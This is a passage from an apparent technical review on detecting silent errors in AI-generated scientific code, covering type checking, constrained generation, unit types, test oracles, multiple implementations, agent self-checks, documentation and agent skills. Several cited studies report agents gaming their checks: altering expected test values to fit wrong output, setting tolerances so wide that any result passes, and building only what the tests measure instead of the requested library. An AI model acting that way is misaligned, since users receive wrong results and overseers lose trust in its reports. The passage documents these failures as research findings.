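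Type checkers catch some silent errors. mypy reports an error when a program sets a field that the class doesn't define, so it would catch the misspelt field in `solver.max_iteration = 500`. But it allows a program to ignore what a function returns, so it accepts `prices.drop(columns="supplier_price")`, which discards the new table.

### Constraining the model as it writes

Constrained generation applies the check while the model is writing:

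1. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token.
2. The software that runs the model picks a token and adds it to the text so far.
3. A parser checks whether the text could still grow into code that the rules allow.
4. If it could, the model moves on to the next token. If not, the software picks a different one.

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) built such rules from libraries' documentation in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*. Their program used `inspect` to extract each function and its arguments, then turned the result into a grammar, a formal list of permitted sequences. A grammar for pandas, for example, would permit only `cel` after `pd.read_ex`.

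The grammar applies only where the code starts with the library's name or its usual abbreviation. It can't block `prices.sort_value()`, because it doesn't connect `prices` with pandas. The method also requires control over how the model picks its tokens, so the researchers used it only with three small open models. With the grammar, the share of programs with a library hallucination fell in six of nine combinations of model and benchmark, but the share of correct programs also fell in six.

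Rules that block valid code can do more harm than good. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) reported that applying type rules to TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types, more than halved compilation errors and increased the share of correct programs. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, retested the method on the same six models, with ten runs per problem, and found that unconstrained generation did better in nearly every setting. With Qwen-2.5-32B at the least random setting, 82.3% of the unconstrained programs passed one benchmark's tests, compared with 72.3% of the constrained ones.

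The rules didn't cover all of TypeScript. They rejected any call to a function defined later in the program, which TypeScript allows. In one problem, the model had to count palindromes. Without constraints, it called `isPalindrome` and defined that function below. When the constraints were applied, the parser blocked the name after `is`, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The resulting code had no type errors but gave the wrong counts.

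In a separate test, Biagiola and colleagues used a grammar that covered all of TOML, a simple format for settings files. Constraining models to this grammar improved the results by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. A library's documentation is rarely that complete. If it leaves out a real argument, a grammar built from it stops the model from using that argument.

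### What static analysis caught

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also measured how well four methods detect errors in finished code: the type checkers mypy and Pyright, their grammar, and the language model o3-mini, which had to judge whether the code would run. The first three are forms of static analysis, which examines code without running it. Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemma 2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B wrote the programs in response to questions from three benchmarks of Python tasks that require libraries: DS-1000 (7 libraries), Odex (79) and BigCodeBench (139).

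The study counted an error whenever a program failed to run. It classified the failure as a library hallucination if it was one of four Python errors, such as a missing module or a wrong argument. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Method | All errors detected | Library hallucinations detected |
|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 16–82% | 14–85% |
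| mypy | 4–81% | 3–70% |
| Grammar | 4–22% | 6–20% |
| o3-mini as judge | 6–73% | 2–78% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 16% to 70% for all errors, which leaves out Pyright's 82% for GPT-4 on Odex. Only 43% of the programs that Pyright flagged there failed. All six models are several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

Some detections were also accidental. The researchers inspected 200 hallucinations from each benchmark by hand. On DS-1000, mypy or Pyright flagged 56.7% of them but identified the real fault in only 37.6%. On BigCodeBench, the figures were 23.0% and 10.0%.

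For each inspected case, the annotators also judged whether any static tool could plausibly have caught the error. The next table lists the causes they found, and its last row gives their estimate of the most that static tools could have caught.

| Cause | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| A type changed or became hard to follow within the program | 57.1% | 42.4% | 34.2% |
| The code contradicted the library's definitions | 14.7% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
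| The fault depended on the data | 8.5% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| The request left the input or output unclear | 1.1% | 36.9% | 34.1% |
| The benchmark's tests were faulty or too narrow | 18.6% | 8.0% | 18.1% |
| **A static tool could have caught it** | **77.0%** | **70.5%** | **48.5%** |

Miranda-Pena and colleagues consider the first two causes detectable in principle. On Odex, the upper bound is well above the total for those two causes, partly because many of the faulty functions returned nothing, which a type checker easily detects.

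Not all of these limits are permanent. Better type information would help with the first cause. For example, some operations on a pandas table return one type for a single column and another for two, and a tool could track this. Faulty tests are a problem with the benchmarks and have little bearing on ordinary programs.

A static tool checks code without access to the data, so it can't determine whether a filter will leave a table empty or whether a column contains both numbers and text. It also can't determine what the user meant by an unclear request. A newer model may make fewer mistakes of these kinds, but a static tool still won't detect the ones that remain.

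### Possible calls and intended calls

Even a tool that reached the study's ceiling would miss most silent errors, because the study counted only programs that failed to run. These checks can confirm that a call is possible, but not that it is the call the task needs.

The same study illustrates this with a repair experiment, in which o3-mini received the code of each program that had crashed, along with Pyright's report, and had to fix the problem. The next table shows the results for GPT-4's programs, calculated from the published rates.

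| Benchmark | | Crashed | Ran but failed the tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Before repair | 23.2% | 29.1% | 47.7% |
| | After repair | 17.9% | 33.4% | 48.7% |
| Odex | Before repair | 43.0% | 21.8% | 35.2% |
| | After repair | 31.9% | 24.9% | 43.2% |
| BigCodeBench | Before repair | 20.4% | 33.6% | 46.0% |
| | After repair | 19.6% | 34.3% | 46.1% |

On Odex, most of the programs that stopped crashing also became correct. On DS-1000, the crash rate fell by 5.3 percentage points, but the share of correct programs rose by only 1.0 point, so most of the repairs replaced a crash with a wrong result. Some tests may have failed because the request was unclear, not because the code was bad.

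Constrained generation can also replace a visible error with a silent one. One task asked for a horizontal stem plot, a chart that draws a line to each data point. Without the grammar, the model passed Matplotlib an argument called `use_line_collection`, which the installed version rejected. The call was anachronistic because Matplotlib once had this argument and later removed it, though the researchers call it imaginary. With the grammar, the model used three real arguments for the style of the lines and markers. None of them sets the orientation, so the program draws a vertical chart without an error.

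Checking that a function exists may also become less useful as models improve, because more of the remaining wrong answers name real functions, as in Cipollone and colleagues' NumPy tests. Checking calls against a list of the library's functions would miss all of those errors.

*openJiuwen* (2026) describes a system for running coding agents that sends the model a ranked, shortened list of type errors and other warnings after each relevant code change. The paper similarly notes that this feedback doesn't establish that the program's logic is correct or that the task is complete. To check whether a program does what it was meant to do, a tool needs a separate statement of the intention, such as the experts' versions that the verifier for MOOSE files had.

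The static checks are still worth running. They take a few seconds at most and can catch an error before the agent wastes time on a long simulation.

### Types that carry units

A library's developers can encode part of the intention in its types. *CORSIKA 8* (2026) describes a C++ program for simulating particle cascades in which each physical quantity has a type that records seven exponents, one for each basic dimension, such as length, mass and time. A speed has 1 for length, −1 for time and 0 for the rest. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and two quantities can be added only if their exponents match. The compiler, which translates the code into a runnable program, checks this before the program runs.

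*Decidable By Construction* (2026) works through the formula *F* − *ma*, force minus mass times acceleration. Both terms are in kg·m/s², so the compiler accepts the subtraction. If the programmer uses velocity instead of acceleration, the second term is in kg·m/s and the compiler rejects the line. With plain numbers, code with the same mistake would run and give a plausible result. The compiler would still accept *F* + *ma*, because a wrong sign doesn't change the units.

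Checking dimensions alone wouldn't catch a crystal size given in nanometres where the library expects ångströms, since both units measure length. Trail of Bits' *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis* (2026), a guide for writers of financial software, warns that units must be consistent even when dimensions match. The types in *CORSIKA 8* also convert values to common base units. If pymatgen used such types, it could reject the bare number in `Lattice.cubic(0.543)` and correctly convert a value given as 0.543 nanometres.

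Scientific programmers haven't widely adopted unit checking, according to *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024). One obstacle is the work of adding units to existing code. *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification* (2020) reports that scientific programs of 10,000 lines had about 1,000 variables. Somebody has to supply the first units before a checker can infer many of the others.

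Trail of Bits' *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model labels the quantities in a program with their dimensions and then looks for mismatches. The security firm tested it on unit errors from its own unpublished audits. The tool found 93% of them on average, while the model found 50% when given a plain request. This is evidence that explicit units can expose errors that a model would otherwise miss, but the firm was testing its own product and gives no rate of false alarms. The labels can also be wrong, because the model has to guess them from the code.

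Richer types can help with other mistakes too. A mapping library could declare latitude and longitude as separate types, so that a type checker would report a swap:

```python
Latitude = NewType("Latitude", float)
Longitude = NewType("Longitude", float)

def place(longitude: Longitude, latitude: Latitude): ...

place(Latitude(48.9), Longitude(2.4))   # type error
```

The agent still has to label each number correctly.

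A type checker can also catch swallowed arguments if the library declares exactly which names a parameter like `**options` may collect. Magiera (2022) proposed a way to do this in *PEP 692*, and Python adopted it in version 3.12. If `sm.smooth` had such a declaration, a type checker would reject `win=3`, although Python would still run the call. The declaration doesn't suit every library. In the online discussion of *PEP 692*, one user complained that it can't list some names and also allow any others, which many functions need to do.

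Checking units wouldn't catch a wrong divisor in the `np.std` call. If the eight values are lengths in metres, dividing by *N* and dividing by *N* − 1 both give a standard deviation in metres.

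## Checking the results

The surest way to detect a wrong number is to compare it with the correct one, which the user usually doesn't have. Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of finding a reliable way to judge whether an output is correct. Running the same code again doesn't help, because it repeats the same error. An agent that wrongly assumes NumPy divides by *N* − 1 by default will treat the result of `np.std(values)` as a sample standard deviation every time it runs the line.

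*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles. Mughal and Bilal argue that trust in a verdict should depend on where the expected answer came from. Their example is a function that checks for leap years. The right answer for 1900 is "no", because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. A test that expects "no" looks the same whether its writer took the answer from the written rule, another program, a model's memory or the function's own output. A test based on the function's own output detects later changes to the function but accepts any error already in it.

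### Cases with a known answer

In the drug trial from an earlier example, the counts of patients give an odds ratio of 16 by hand. An agent can run that small table of 20 patients through its code before it uses the real data:

```python
dose = [[0]] * 10 + [[1]] * 10
recovered = [1] * 2 + [0] * 8 + [1] * 8 + [0] * 2
model = LogisticRegression().fit(dose, recovered)
np.exp(model.coef_[0, 0])    # about 3.9 instead of 16
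```

An agent can compare scikit-learn's output with the answer it knows to be correct for one easy case. The mismatch reveals the library's default penalty, even if the agent didn't know the penalty existed.

Checking a library call on a simple example catches an error only if the error changes the result for that example. Suppose an agent checks SciPy's t-test on a textbook example with two groups of equal size. Student's test and Welch's test give the same test statistic in this case, so a check of that statistic passes even if the agent used the wrong test.

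The test must also call the function the way the real program does. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines models that write programs for checking agents' work. One such program, written by Qwen3.7 Plus, treated a missing optional argument as empty, although the documentation gave it a default value. The model tested its program on valid solutions, but every test supplied the argument, so none reached the error.

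### Totals and bounds

Some rules hold for every correct answer. A probability lies between 0 and 1, a latitude lies between −90 and 90, and the amount of a substance in a sealed box stays constant. An agent can check the real output against such rules without first working out the expected answer to an example.

Many wrong answers also satisfy these rules. With the default penalty, the model of the drug trial predicts 3.4 recoveries among the untreated patients and 6.6 among the treated ones. The correct numbers are 2 and 8, which also add up to 10. In the MOOSE simulations, adding up the flow across the outer edges would reveal a hole that wrongly absorbs the substance, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong diffusivity, because the substance is conserved however fast it spreads.

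### Relations between two runs

A user who doesn't know the right output for either of two inputs may still know how the outputs should be related. Metamorphic testing checks for that relationship. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the method to a 1998 proposal by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu, and gives the example that squaring a number and squaring its negative must produce the same result.

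A more useful relation for the drug trial is that the odds ratio for a full dose shouldn't depend on whether the table records doses in grams or milligrams, but with the default penalty it does. This check works on real data with many columns, where nobody could calculate the answer by hand.

Other true relations miss the same error. For example, swapping the labels "treated" and "untreated" should invert the odds ratio, and it does with or without the penalty. A relation can also be wrong. According to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), people usually guess relations, extract them from data or collect them from crowds. The paper describes optimisation as a rare exception because optimisation theory supplies provably valid relations.

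A tester can check whether a set of relations is good enough by putting deliberate errors into a program and counting how many the relations expose. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind for small numerical programs.

### Changing an argument to see whether the output moves

The smoothing function from an earlier example calls its argument `window` but accepts any other name and ignores it. Two runs are enough to expose the mistake:

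```python
smooth([0, 0, 10, 0, 0], win=3)    # [2, 2, 2, 2, 2]
smooth([0, 0, 10, 0, 0], win=1)    # [2, 2, 2, 2, 2]
```

Averaging over a single point should return the original list. The output didn't change when `win` did, so the argument has no effect. The agent can run this check without knowing the correct output, as long as it knows that changing `win` should change the result.

An argument can also have no effect because of the data. `na_position` changes nothing in a table without missing prices, so the test data has to include at least one missing price. The output of functions that use random numbers changes between runs even when the arguments stay the same, so the agent has to fix the random seed, the number that determines the random sequence.

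Changing an argument to see whether the output changes does little to show whether the default is right. Setting `ddof` to 1 instead of 0 changes the standard deviation, which proves that the argument works but not which value the user needs. An agent that hasn't considered `ddof` also won't think to test it.

### A second implementation

Calculating the same standard deviation with NumPy and pandas produces two different numbers, which alerts the agent to a problem even if it doesn't know that the libraries use different default divisors. It still has to find out which number is right. Agreement between two programs is reassuring only to the extent that they wouldn't make the same mistake.

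In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested whether programs written by different agents fail independently. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, which applies 15 geometric conditions to radar data. In place of the programmers, they used five agent systems, with 23 models between them, to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed 200 trial cases. They then ran these 48 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

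Twenty-seven programs never failed. Among the others, at least two failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115 if their failures had been independent. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05.

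Despite the shared mistakes, combining programs helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. These averages exaggerate the benefit, because one very poor program caused over half of all the failures. Without it, the single programs averaged about 173. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that two programs usually made the same mistake and outvoted the third.

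The agents in this experiment worked from a full written specification, so the results don't show how often two models misremember the same default. But models learn from much of the same public code, and there is no reason to expect their mistakes about a library to be more independent than their mistakes in geometry. Mughal and Bilal rank agreement among programs by the same model as the weakest kind of reference, below a comparison of existing programs and well below a separately developed reference, though they base this ranking on reasoning rather than measurement.

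For a short calculation, an agent can write out the formula instead of calling the library. A standard deviation takes about three lines, and the agent has to choose the divisor in one of them.

### How well agents check their own work

*OSWorld-Science* found that some agents checked little more than row counts. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of ten agents on command-line tasks, found that the agents nearly always checked something but missed many errors. Language models read the record of each run and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then recreated that solution in a fresh environment and graded it with the benchmark's tests.

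| Measure | Average of the ten agents |
|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.4% |
| Reported errors that were real | 92.7% |
| Solutions that passed the agent's check and were right | 51.5% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% |

A reported error was therefore good evidence that a solution was wrong, but only about half of the solutions that passed were right. This is partly because the averages imply that only about three in ten of the first solutions were right, so a pass still made a solution considerably more likely to be right. Checking and repairing together increased the share of right solutions by 25 percentage points.

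Agents are less likely to notice a plausible wrong value than an error message. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted faults in agents' tools. The agents reported the fault 91% of the time when the tool returned an error message, but 59% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value.

Agents may not investigate a result even when it is implausible. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 published physics papers and asked them to reproduce the numerical results. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the methods but 21% for data accuracy. No agent fully reproduced a paper. When an output looked wrong or was empty, the agents "almost never" reasoned back to the cause. They also rarely tested a routine on a simple case with a known solution.

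In one task, the agent had to reconstruct a laser pulse but left out `fftshift`, which reorders an array for a Fourier transform (a conversion between frequencies and times). The pulse should have been centred on time 0 but landed at −500 femtoseconds, and the intensity in the output window was practically zero. Checking where the pulse peaked would have exposed the error. In another task, Codex's scripts ran without an error but produced no output.

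Qiu and colleagues didn't count how often agents tried to explain an anomaly, and the models they studied date from early 2026 or earlier. Hamdi and colleagues' November 2026 study of newer models suggests that much has changed since then, although the tasks in that study came with far more detailed specifications.

Asking agents to write more tests doesn't seem to help them fix more bugs. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts to fix bugs in Python projects. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the bugs and fixed 71.8% of them, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files for 97.6% and fixed 63.4%. Telling four models to write more or fewer test files changed the number of bugs fixed by at most 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant.

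These files had more print statements than assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false. This may explain part of the result, because printing a value helps catch an error only if the agent knows what the value should be. However, *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests in open-source projects and found only a modest difference between agents and people. About 15% of the agents' assertions were weak, such as checking only that a result exists, a somewhat higher share than in human tests.

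### Tests that have to reject wrong code

Evaluating a test well requires running it on code with known errors, because a test that accepts everything also accepts correct code. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's test as successful only if it accepts the correct program and rejects the faulty ones supplied with the task. The tasks use the finite element method, which divides an object into small pieces to calculate how it bends or stretches.

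One task concerns the stiffness of a beam, which depends on two numbers, `Iy` and `Iz`, one for each direction of bending. A faulty version swaps them, which has the same effect as passing two arguments in the wrong order. The stiffness matrix, a 12-by-12 table of numbers, has to be symmetric, but it is still symmetric after the swap, so a symmetry check misses the error.

A known answer exposes it. If one end of the beam is fixed and a force *F* pushes on the other, the free end moves by

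*F* *L*³ / (3 *E* *I*),

where *L* is the beam's length, *E* the stiffness of its material and *I* the number for that direction. In the test, *I* is 0.04 in one direction and 0.06 in the other. The end should move by 0.032 millimetres in the first direction, but with the numbers swapped it moves by 0.021. Had the test used a beam with a square cross-section, the two numbers would have been equal and the swap would have passed.

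GPT-5 was the best test writer among the 2025 models, scoring 73.8%. On Hamdi and colleagues' harder tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 had written correct code in 87.1% of single attempts but scored 49.9% at writing tests. In both benchmarks, the models were told what each test should examine, so the scores don't measure whether a model would choose the right test on its own.

When agents chose their own tests, they often chose poor ones. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which an agent submitted wrong code after checking it. The same run can appear in several rows of this table.

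| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of case | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested only a perfect cube, and its code failed on distorted shapes |
| Only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took symmetry and similar properties as proof that its formulas were right |
| Same mistake in test and code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used it in both |
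| Test altered to fit the output | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with its own wrong one |
| Code altered after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula and submitted it untested |
| Tolerance too wide | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected result, so zero would have passed |

Language models assigned these labels, and the three judging models agreed completely on only 104 of the runs. The study also left out successful runs. Agents that wrote correct code may have used equally weak checks, so the table doesn't show how much the agents would have gained from better checks.

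### A separate tester

More than a quarter of those runs had a test that repeated the code's own mistake, which is a reason to have different agents write the code and the tests. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The tester received the task description and a compiled version of the program, which it could run but not read. It wrote tests, told the coder what had gone wrong, and kept the tests for the next version. Only the tester could approve a submission.

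In one task, the program had to calculate how a rubber-like material deforms. Fable's first version matched a known answer for a uniform deformation to about 10⁻¹¹. Astra then tried other loads and shapes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one formula, which left four failures. In another test, Astra shifted the object's whole boundary by the same distance. The inside should have moved with it but didn't. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and the third version passed all 27 of Astra's checks and the benchmark's own.

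With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, the estimated chance of getting three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8%. The best single agent, Claude Opus 5, reached 78.8%. Part of that difference may come from the models rather than the pairing, since the researchers didn't test Fable or Astra as single agents that could run their code. The pair also did slightly better than with Fable as coder and Astra as tester, although Fable had scored much lower than Astra at writing tests.

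### When agents build only what the tests measure

Agents can treat a good set of tests as a substitute for the task. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a table component for web pages as a reusable library, and explicitly ruled out a one-off demo. Their 222 tests checked the table's behavior by operating a demo page that was supposed to use the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run these tests while it worked and see which ones failed, but could not see the tests' code.

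The six runs without the tests produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests. With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. But in seven of the 12, the agent built at least one main feature, such as sorting, directly into the demo page, and the library's own version was unused or missing. One run with GPT-5.5 passed 221 tests but contained no library.

Ma and colleagues tested whether programs were using the library by replacing its code for resizing columns with code that does nothing. One of Claude Opus 4.7's programs then failed 12 of the 29 resizing tests, but one of GPT-5.5's still passed all 29, so it wasn't using the library to resize columns.

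Keeping some tests secret wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the demo pages behaved correctly. The tests needed to use the library the user had asked for. The study shows that this can happen, but two agents and 18 runs are too few to estimate how often.

Testing against a single known answer carries a similar risk. An agent told that the odds ratio should be 16 could turn off the penalty or multiply the result by 4.1. Both changes would pass the test, but only turning off the penalty would also give the right answer in a second case with different counts.

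### What each check costs and requires

The next table compares the checks on two errors from the examples above: the ignored argument `win=3` and the default penalty in the drug trial.

| Check | Extra work | What the user or agent must know | Ignored argument | Default penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | One small run and working out the answer | The right result for one case | Exposes it | Exposes it |
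| Total or bound | Almost none | A rule that every right answer obeys | Misses it | Misses it |
| Relation between two runs | A second run | How the output should respond to a change in the input | Depends on the relation | Exposes it if the dose changes units |
| Changed argument | A second run | That the argument should matter | Exposes it | Misses it unless the agent thinks of `C` |
| Second implementation | Finding or writing another program | How to settle a disagreement | Exposes it | Exposes it if the other program has no penalty |

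Changing an argument requires the least knowledge, and an agent could do it routinely for each argument it sets. For arguments it leaves out, checking the output against a known answer is better because the agent doesn't have to suspect any particular default. The answer can come from a textbook, a hand calculation or a published result, but somebody has to know the subject well enough to recognise a suitable case.

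If a simulation takes a day to run, a second run to test a relation takes another day, while a small case with a known answer may finish in seconds. However, the user can't tell from a small case whether the full simulation divides space finely enough, and may still need a second run on a finer grid.

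## Giving agents documentation and making libraries reject bad calls

Checking results catches a bad call after the agent has written it, but including the right documentation in the agent's prompt might prevent the mistake. Gao and Chen found in their logs that agents seldom open library references on their own, so several research groups supplied the documentation and measured the effect.

### Running code for changed functions

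For *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), Ashik, Wang and colleagues collected 270 changes to the interfaces of eight Python libraries, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. In 45 cases the developers had withdrawn a function, or announced that they would, and recommended a replacement. In 128 they had changed a function's name, arguments or return type, and in 97 they had added a function. Eleven models wrote a short example program for each change, using either a brief description of the change or that description plus the function's full documentation.

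A judging model first checked whether each program used the changed interface at all. The researchers then ran the programs that did, using the right version of the library. With only the description, 74.64% of the programs used the new interface, and 42.55% of those ran. With the documentation, 92.87% used it, and 66.36% of those ran.

The percentages for running code leave out programs that ignored the change, so they look better than the overall success rate. Counts for GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the eleven models, show how many of all 270 changes ended in a program that used the new interface and ran:

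| What the model received | Withdrawn (45) | Changed (128) | New (97) | All (270) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 25 | 94 | 34 | 153 |
| Description and documentation | 40 | 87 | 68 | 195 |
| The same, plus instructions to reason and check the code | 40 | 96 | 79 | 215 |

Documentation helped most with new functions, which the model couldn't have known. For changed functions it slightly reduced the number of programs that ran.

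GPT-4o mini sometimes relied on memory even when it was given documentation. For example, it was given the documentation for `unique_values`, a function added in NumPy 2.0 that returns the distinct values in an array. It called the older `np.unique` instead and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. That mistake is harmless because both functions find the same values. Ignoring a changed argument is riskier, because nothing alerts the user if the old call still runs. Among the programs that failed to adopt a changed function's new interface, 43.4% called the right function but ignored the change to its arguments.

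Because all eleven models were trained on data from before December 2023, they hadn't seen most of the changes, but the rates are now out of date. The study is also weak evidence about silent errors because it counted a program as correct if it ran, even if it used an unsuitable default.

### Less common and private libraries

*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries: Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy. For each function, a model saw code with one call missing, along with the output the call should produce. It passed if its call gave that output, so the tests could catch silent errors.

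Four models tried the tasks with no documentation, with five pages found by keyword search, and with only the right page. The table shows their average pass rates for pandas and Ibis, which offers one interface to many databases.

| Library | No documentation | Five pages from a search | The right page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis | 19% | 57% | 74% |
| pandas | 56% | 80% | 91% |

The search results raised average pass rates by 83% to 220% across the four less common libraries. But the researchers had built each task from an example in the documentation, and the page they supplied contained that example, so a model could often pass by copying it.

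The researchers therefore ran another test on 133 Ivy functions, using documentation pages whose examples didn't match the task. Documentation still raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score from 56% to 83%. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 66% with the mismatched example and 78% with the example deleted. The models often copied the example's usage even though the task needed something else.

None of the models could correctly call Polars' `ewm_std`, even when given the right documentation page. This function calculates a standard deviation that gives more weight to recent values. The arguments `com` and `span` both control how quickly the weights fade, but on different scales. Setting `com=3` gives a smoothing factor of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, while `span=3` gives 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The larger Qwen model used `span`, even though the task needed `com` and the example on the page used `com`. Both calls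 run, but they give different numbers.

*To See is Not to Master* tested libraries that the models were unlikely to have seen, as a stand-in for a company's private code. Its prompts included the signature and description of every function each task required, so retrieval errors could not affect the results. With this documentation, the single-attempt pass rate on 187 tasks for numba-cuda, a library for programming graphics processors, rose from 35.88% to 44.22% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 29.95% to 39.04% for DeepSeek-V3. Even so, none of the four models tested solved half the tasks on a first attempt for either numba-cuda or a second library, ndonnx.

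The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Chen and colleagues asked for one call, often with a matching example on the page, whereas these tasks required a whole function that might need several calls. The models were also old and couldn't run their code. A coding agent would have seen an error message after some of the failures and could have tried again.

### An agent skill, part by part

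Documentation describes what each function in a library does, while an agent skill explains how to do a job with the library and often supplies working files. The harness puts only each skill's name and a short description in the prompt. If the model selects a skill as relevant, it opens the full instructions, and then any scripts or reference files they mention. In the collection by Kassis and colleagues, the median description is 67 tokens long and the median instruction file is 2,857, so an unused skill takes up little of the prompt.

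Lei (2026), in *FUSION*, describes skills for twenty nuclear-physics programs. Each skill has six parts:

1. Installation: the skill downloads the program from its authors' site, at a fixed ("pinned") version where possible, so that the instructions match the code.
2. Inputs: it contains input files that reproduce known results. The agent edits the closest one instead of writing a file from memory. Lei considers this the most important part.
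3. Execution: a script runs the program in a clean folder and enforces conventions that the program needs but doesn't check.
4. Outputs: a guide lists which file holds which result, with its units and sign.
5. Failure modes: a record describes how the program goes wrong. TALYS, which simulates nuclear reactions, exits with status zero even after a fatal error, so the agent must never rely on its exit status.
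6. A known result: the agent has to reproduce it to a stated tolerance before reporting anything new.

In one recorded session, Lei asked an agent to calculate how neutrons scatter from zirconium-90, using a published set of formulas for the forces involved. The formulas define the radius of the nucleus as

*R* = *r*₀ *A*ₜ^(1/3),

where *A*ₜ is the number of protons and neutrons in the target and *r*₀ is a constant. FRESCO, the program that did the calculation, normally uses

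*R* = *r*₀ (*A*ₚ^(1/3) + *A*ₜ^(1/3)),

where *A*ₚ is the same number for the incoming particle. For a neutron and zirconium-90, *A*ₚ is 1 and *A*ₜ is 90, so the second formula makes the radius (1 + 4.48)/4.48 = 1.22 times as large. FRESCO would have printed a smooth, plausible curve without a warning. The agent, which had loaded the FRESCO skill, set *A*ₚ to zero in the input file, and two other programs then gave the same answer to six digits.

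Reproducing a known result shows that the program is working and that the skill operates it correctly. It can't show that a new calculation is right, because the user may still have chosen an unsuitable model or values.

Skills can also contain errors. Repeated reviews of one FUSION skill found 30 defects, some of which Lei had introduced while fixing earlier ones. Version 0.3.0 had no independent users when Lei described it in October 2026. Lei also didn't compare agents with and without the skills, so FUSION is an example of what careful skills contain, but the number of errors they prevent is unknown.

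### Gains from skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these comparisons to find a benefit, ran 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and harness. Skills chosen for each task raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The pass rate rose most on natural science tasks, from 42.0% to 70.8%, while on software engineering tasks it rose from 37.6% to 49.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that models have seen fewer of the specialised procedures that scientific tasks require.

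The average probably overstates the benefit of a typical skill, because the designers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. When three agents wrote their own skills before starting, their pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skill. Some of these skills stated errors as fact, as one would expect from an agent that writes down a faulty memory and then relies on it.

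*SciVisAgentSkills* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents skills for four programs that turn scientific data into images. Each skill pins the program's version, condenses its documentation and includes tested code. It also addresses earlier mistakes by agents, such as saving a picture of the whole program window instead of the image inside it. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 each attempted 108 tasks three times. A judging model and several automatic measures scored the results out of 100.

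| Tasks | Claude Code, without and with skills | Codex, without and with skills |
|---|---|---|
| General visualisation (ParaView) | 62.6, 73.9 | 60.2, 66.7 |
| Molecules (VMD) | 61.5, 64.3 | 62.3, 73.1 |
| Microscope images (napari) | 52.8, 59.0 | 41.9, 55.0 |
| Shapes and structures in data (TTK) | 45.2, 73.6 | 76.4, 83.7 |
| Identifying an unknown object (ParaView) | 41.5, 69.1 | 43.3, 47.8 |

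Every average rose, though Claude Code's gain on molecules was smaller than the variation between runs. The model may already have known VMD well, since the program is old and well documented.

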